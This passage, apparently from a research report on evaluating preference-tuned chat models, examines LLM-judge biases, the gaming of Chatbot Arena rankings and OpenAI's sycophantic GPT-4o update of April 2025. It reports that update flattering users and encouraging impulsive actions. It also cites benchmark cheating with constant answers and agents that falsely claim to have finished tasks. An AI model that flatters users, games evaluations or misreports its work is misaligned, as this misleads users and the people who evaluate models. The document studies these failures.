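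On the real leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with so few models the evidence for an improvement is borderline (p = 0.07). The correlation was 0.75 for the 23 models that Liu, Liu and Cohan compared a year later.

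The adjustment assumes that answers should be compared at equal length. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, the adjustment can remove some of the credit it deserves. It also attributes to length anything that varies with length across a model's answers. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting a model's answers to a few characters unless they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the defeats to shortness, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They now penalise large values of φ, which reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

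Some of the length effect also survives. After adjustment, the detailed and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo still scored 51.6% and 41.9%.

A judge's preference for length can also affect the training labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs in which the larger model's answer always counted as better. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and did poorly on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers think that GPT-4o preferred longer answers when labelling and that the length adjustment penalised the trained model's longer answers, but they did not test this directly.

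### Answer order

To measure order bias, Norman and colleagues showed each judge the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. A judge without the bias picks the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, while GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs from public DPO datasets. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts. The researchers also tested eight cheaper models, such as JEV, that return probabilities without writing any text, and order affected all eight.

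Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from even on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order changed its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in one. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first position instead, choosing it in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, compared with 4.2% for the second.

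Soumik found almost no order bias in any of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, so it probably misses a bias that appears only when the judge has to choose.

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This cancels the bias, but it doubles the number of judgements and discards information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four older open-weight judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. At that rate, only about 359 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would produce a clear winner.

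Soumik's results show the same trade-off. Judging each pair in both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, doing so lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a tie counts as an error on LLMBar but as half a win in a win rate.

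A better prompt can reduce ties. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 reason step by step and grade five criteria before each verdict, ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench was 69.5%, up from 58.0% with one order and a minimal prompt.

### Formatting and tone

The last column of the table above shows that formatting biased most judges more than length did. Soumik paired markdown answers with plain prose versions of the same content and balanced their order. Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of the judges.

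Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which should remove more of the bias but also removes any real benefit of good formatting.

Style-adjusted ratings extend the regression used for length control by adding terms for differences in features such as headings, lists and bold text. The ratings are then calculated with those terms set to zero. Chatbot Arena publishes such ratings based on human votes. Like length control, the method also removes any differences in quality that correlate with the features it measures, and it does not adjust for other features.

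Judges also react to tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested them on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical probability-only judge fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 judges that write out an explanation were less biased overall across the tests.

A preference for confident answers would be a greater concern, but there is little evidence for it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists it as a known bias of judges but gives no measurement.

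Adjusting for length or style also doesn't stop deliberate manipulation. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a model that gave every prompt the same uninformative answer achieved top-ranked scores on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, even with AlpacaEval 2's length control.

### A judge's own text and its relatives' text

A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten recent judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave other models' answers. GPT-5.5 scored its own answers higher by 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51, while Grok 4.3 scored its own lower by 0.67. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

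Hard questions can also make a judge seem to favour its own answers, because a judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer out of uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts equally poor answers from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

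Awuni and colleagues took similar care in testing whether judges favour their own model family. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, but no judge assessed its own answers. The researchers compared the support that the same answers received from different judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the rest, and Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the rest, a gap of 7.6 points in both cases. Comparing one judge's support for different families' answers would be misleading, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. On that comparison, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no such gap.

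Judges from all four families favoured text from their own family, by an average of 6.7 points. Controlling for human verdicts on the same pairs did not reduce this preference. Familiarity may explain much of it, since the judges assigned text from their own family about twice as high a probability per token as other text. Controlling for that probability reduced the preference by 61%.

The simplest remedy for family preference is to use a judge from an unrelated family, or a panel that represents several families equally. In a sweep, family preference matters less than length bias, because every run starts from the same model and should benefit from the preference about equally. In the Qwen3 sweep, for example, the Qwen judge and the unrelated Gemma judge mostly ranked the settings alike.

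### Training data from a relative of the judge

A model can also learn a judge's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, then used the original three models to judge the fine-tuned copies.

The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on their students, the models trained on data from each judge. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average of the two rates is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score depended on the pair of judges. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

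It also weakened as the relationship became more distant. The score was 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the data generators, and 2.8% when the judges came from an older series in the same family.

DPO was much less affected than supervised fine-tuning. The score was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO. That could mean, for example, that a student's win rate is 52.6% with the related judge and 47.4% with the other. A gap of that size still matters when the methods being compared differ by two or three points.

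Such overlaps are common. SP²DPO sets each pair's β from grades by three models, one of which is GPT-5-mini, and the standard judge on AlpacaEval 2 is a version of GPT-4. The two models are only distantly related, so any effect is probably small, but it would not extend to the DPO baseline, which did not use those grades.

Style seems to account for much of the leakage. Rewriting the students' answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Warning the judge about the bias did not help. Correcting the verdicts with a separate calibration set worked best, reducing a related bias measure based on human labels from 17.8 to 7.3.

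### Why a biased judge can favour a smaller β

Length bias affects the choice of β. Suppose people like two runs equally, and each would win 50% of comparisons against the baseline. The run with the smaller β writes longer answers, which raise its log-odds of winning with the judge by 0.305, as in the earlier example. Its win rate becomes 57.6%, so a developer would probably choose it.

A second judge will not reveal a bias it shares with the first, but length control might. Length control could also explain why AlpacaEval 2 results differed from those of the other chat benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, which Mahadik and colleagues tentatively attribute to single-token verdicts. Comparing raw and length-controlled scores for the same runs would help distinguish between the two explanations.

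Judge bias doesn't explain all of the advantage of a small β. In Park and colleagues' experiments, runs with a small β and a length penalty beat β = 0.5 at the same average length. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β in online DPO, scores rose with both the training judge and a larger judge held back for evaluation. Both judges were learned, though, and could share a bias towards a particular style.

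A smaller β can also make a model worse in ways that a judge might miss or even reward. In *The Alignment Paradox*, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 made confident false answers slightly more common. It also raised the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.370 to 0.389. A judge that can't check the facts would have little reason to mark down confident false answers.

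Developers can guard against these biases by recording the average length and amount of formatting of each run's answers alongside its win rate. If the run with the smallest β wins and also produces the longest or most heavily formatted answers, they can convert all the answers to plain text, apply length control and judge them again. If its lead then disappears, human comparisons can show whether people prefer the longer answers. Developers can also train with a length penalty, so that changing β affects answer length less.

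## What public leaderboards and released chat models have shown

Researchers use judge models in place of human raters, and mostly check them against human votes from one website, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Voters there ask their own questions, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed set of prompts. Developers can still tune a model to win votes, and two releases in April 2025 drew attention to the risks of doing so.

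### From votes to ratings

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the people who vote on pairs of unnamed models include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Anyone can vote as often as they like, but a vote affects the ratings only if it is cast before the models' names appear.

The ratings come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, so two models can be compared even if they have never been paired in a battle. Some models appear in far more battles than others, and since July 2025 Arena has given over-represented battles less weight in the fit, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena also discards about 10% of votes by limiting very common prompts, and less than 4% by excluding conversations in which the user tries to identify the model. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

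Human voters have some of the same biases as judge models. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, much as it adjusts for style.

The ratings also depend on what visitors ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The site did not accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters. In a public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified.

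### How few votes separate the top models

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the tenth model had 1,501. That 26-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only 53.7% against the tenth model. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other, and a two-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%.

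In early September, the top two models in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, were two points apart, which is well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 had 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099.

The two models would have been level if about 78 of Claude Fable 5's 27,189 votes, or 0.3%, had been losses instead of wins. Near a win rate of 50%, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate, so a two-point lead corresponds to about 0.29. This rough calculation assumes evenly matched opponents and ignores the weighting of battles, but the true number is unlikely to be very different.

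Collecting more votes makes the rankings more precise, but only slowly. Reliably separating two models two points apart would take about 230,000 votes for each. The leading models' scores are so close that even a small group of careless or dishonest voters could change their order, which makes the filter for unusual voting patterns important.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

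"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies were testing many unnamed versions of a model at once on Chatbot Arena and publishing a score only for the version they released. For January to March 2025, the paper identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

Publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's quality, even if all the versions tested are equally good, just as picking the best run of a sweep does. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes the highest rating. Each measured rating has an even chance of being too high, so the chance that the published one is too high is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

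The size of the error depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, a win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 17 rating points, above the true value. The table gives the expected exaggeration for other cases.

| Equal versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
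|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

On the November 2026 leaderboard, an extra 17 points would have moved the tenth model up to third.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator, LMArena, that they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

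They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. The two scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred one version.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

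LMArena adds that the exaggeration disappears as new votes arrive. If a version has a lucky lead of 17 points after 1,000 votes and then receives 9,000 more, its expected lead falls to under 2 points.

New votes remove only the part of the lead that came from luck. If the versions really differ, choosing the best one gives a lasting advantage with Arena's voters, and LMArena regards this as a benefit of testing. Whether it benefits other users depends on how closely their needs match the voters' preferences.

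### Access to the voters' prompts

Testing more versions also gives a company more data about what voters ask. When Cohere increased the number of versions on the site from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or request a fifth of the data involving its model.

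Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. That figure includes open-weight models, so it is close to the paper's combined total of 38.6% for the two groups.

To find out how much such data might help, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three data mixtures. They varied the share of Arena conversations and filled the rest with instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding examples. The team then used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

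| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Feuer and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with DPO, which raised Arena-Hard scores without improving knowledge.

LMArena objects that this experiment did not measure human votes, since Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model. Some of the gain may also have come from training on more chat data of any kind, because the Arena conversations replaced more specialised examples. A fourth mixture, with chat data from elsewhere, would have tested that. The experiment shows that a model can improve sharply on Arena-style prompts without gaining knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much access to Arena data raises a company's rating.

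Arena, which runs the leaderboard, also argues that companies can't prepare for the test because, by its count, about 70% of each month's prompts are new. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Even without exact repeats, knowing which languages, topics and formats are common would help developers choose training data.

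Removing old models can also distort the ratings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of one model beating another stays the same, but that chance can change as people ask for different things. They simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, where model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. Retiring D before the second kind became common changed the final ranking, because D's old defeats still counted and D could no longer compete on the new tasks.

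### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in early April 2025. Users were puzzled, because the model they could use did not seem better than models ranked below it. A likely explanation, given in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had submitted a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

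In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what the site expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and said it would add the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard and tighten its rules.

The dispute shows that a model can get a high rating without being available to the public. It doesn't show how often this has happened, since most companies' private versions never become public. We can also learn little from it about training methods, because a company can make a model more appealing to voters by changing its data, its reward signals or its instructions.

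### What changed in the rules

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It acknowledged showing the best models more often, but said it did so to improve users' experience.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, covers the problem that arose with Maverick. A company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

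Under a rule adopted in September 2025, LMArena labels scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after its release. It had originally promised this label only for companies that tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a strict limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time. Arena made neither change. Under the 2026 policy, companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell how many versions a company tried before choosing the one on display.

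Arena also does business with the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. This creates a possible conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that any rating is wrong. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the process.

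The argument over rules reflects a disagreement about what votes are for. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said that if private testing helps developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". An update to ChatGPT that month showed how fitting a model to people's preferences can fail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

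OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning with a combination of reward signals, so the episode did not test DPO or β. It is relevant here because user approval was part of both the training and the evidence for releasing the model.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

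Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests. The offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. It had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions. It released the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

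The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in a test based on those ratings. The same can happen in DPO when one judge model labels the preference pairs and a similar judge scores the trained models.

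By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people were exposed to the model even in a few days.

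OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and let some volunteers try certain models before general release.

The episode shows that a serious change in behaviour can pass offline evaluations and a user trial, but not how often this happens. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and one known failure among so few updates is not enough to estimate the failure rate reliably. Milder failures may also have gone unnoticed. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a concern for the whole industry. This suggests that other models have the problem, but does not show how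 many releases it has affected.

We also can't tell from the episode which change caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI made several changes together and reversed them together. Its explanation is plausible, but the company described it as an early assessment. For instance, it had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each left out one change, then measure how sycophantic each version was.

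### Whether voters prefer wrong answers

User approval can also be a poor guide to factual accuracy. A person who asks a question often doesn't know the answer, and few voters will check every claim before choosing between two replies. In July 2026, Arena tried to measure this effect by checking the claims in about 130,000 battles from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard.

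Its system extracts claims specific enough to check on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. In each battle, the reply with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. A reply that makes no checkable claims ties with a largely truthful one and beats a largely false one.

Of more than 2 million claims, 87% of those in text battles and 89% of those in search battles were true. Text replies contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim replies would contain no errors (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult topics, so the real share is likely higher, but voters must still often choose between replies that contain mistakes.

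Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote-based ratings and their factuality scores. When it gave more weight to factuality, most of the top-rated models lost points. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held steady or gained, Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell, and two models from Meta and Baidu dropped sharply.

The correlation was positive, with more accurate models doing slightly better with voters, so these results are not evidence that people prefer false answers. One would also expect the top models to fall on almost any second measure that is only weakly related to the first ranking, because their high rank partly reflects strengths that the second measure does not capture.

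A more likely explanation is that voters miss many errors and judge mainly by other qualities. On Arena, for example, a long reply full of facts may seem thorough and win the vote even though some of the facts are wrong. To test whether people prefer wrong or flattering answers, researchers would need to show them pairs of replies that differ only in accuracy or only in flattery, then repeat the test after telling them which claims are false.

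Arena now offers a ranking that weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%, but it still ranks by votes alone by default. Arena's *Product Changelog* also lists two other new kinds of measurement. AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, replaces voters with reward models trained on their past preferences. These models are likely to reproduce the voters' oversights, and developers who optimise against them could run into the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found in RLHF. The Alignment Index, introduced in October, records whether AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or pretend to have finished a task.

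A developer choosing β can hardly detect small changes in accuracy from votes. The fourfold reduction in β in *The Alignment Paradox* added only about one confident false answer per 200 questions. Even if voters noticed and voted against every one, the win rate would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point, or less than two points on Arena's scale.
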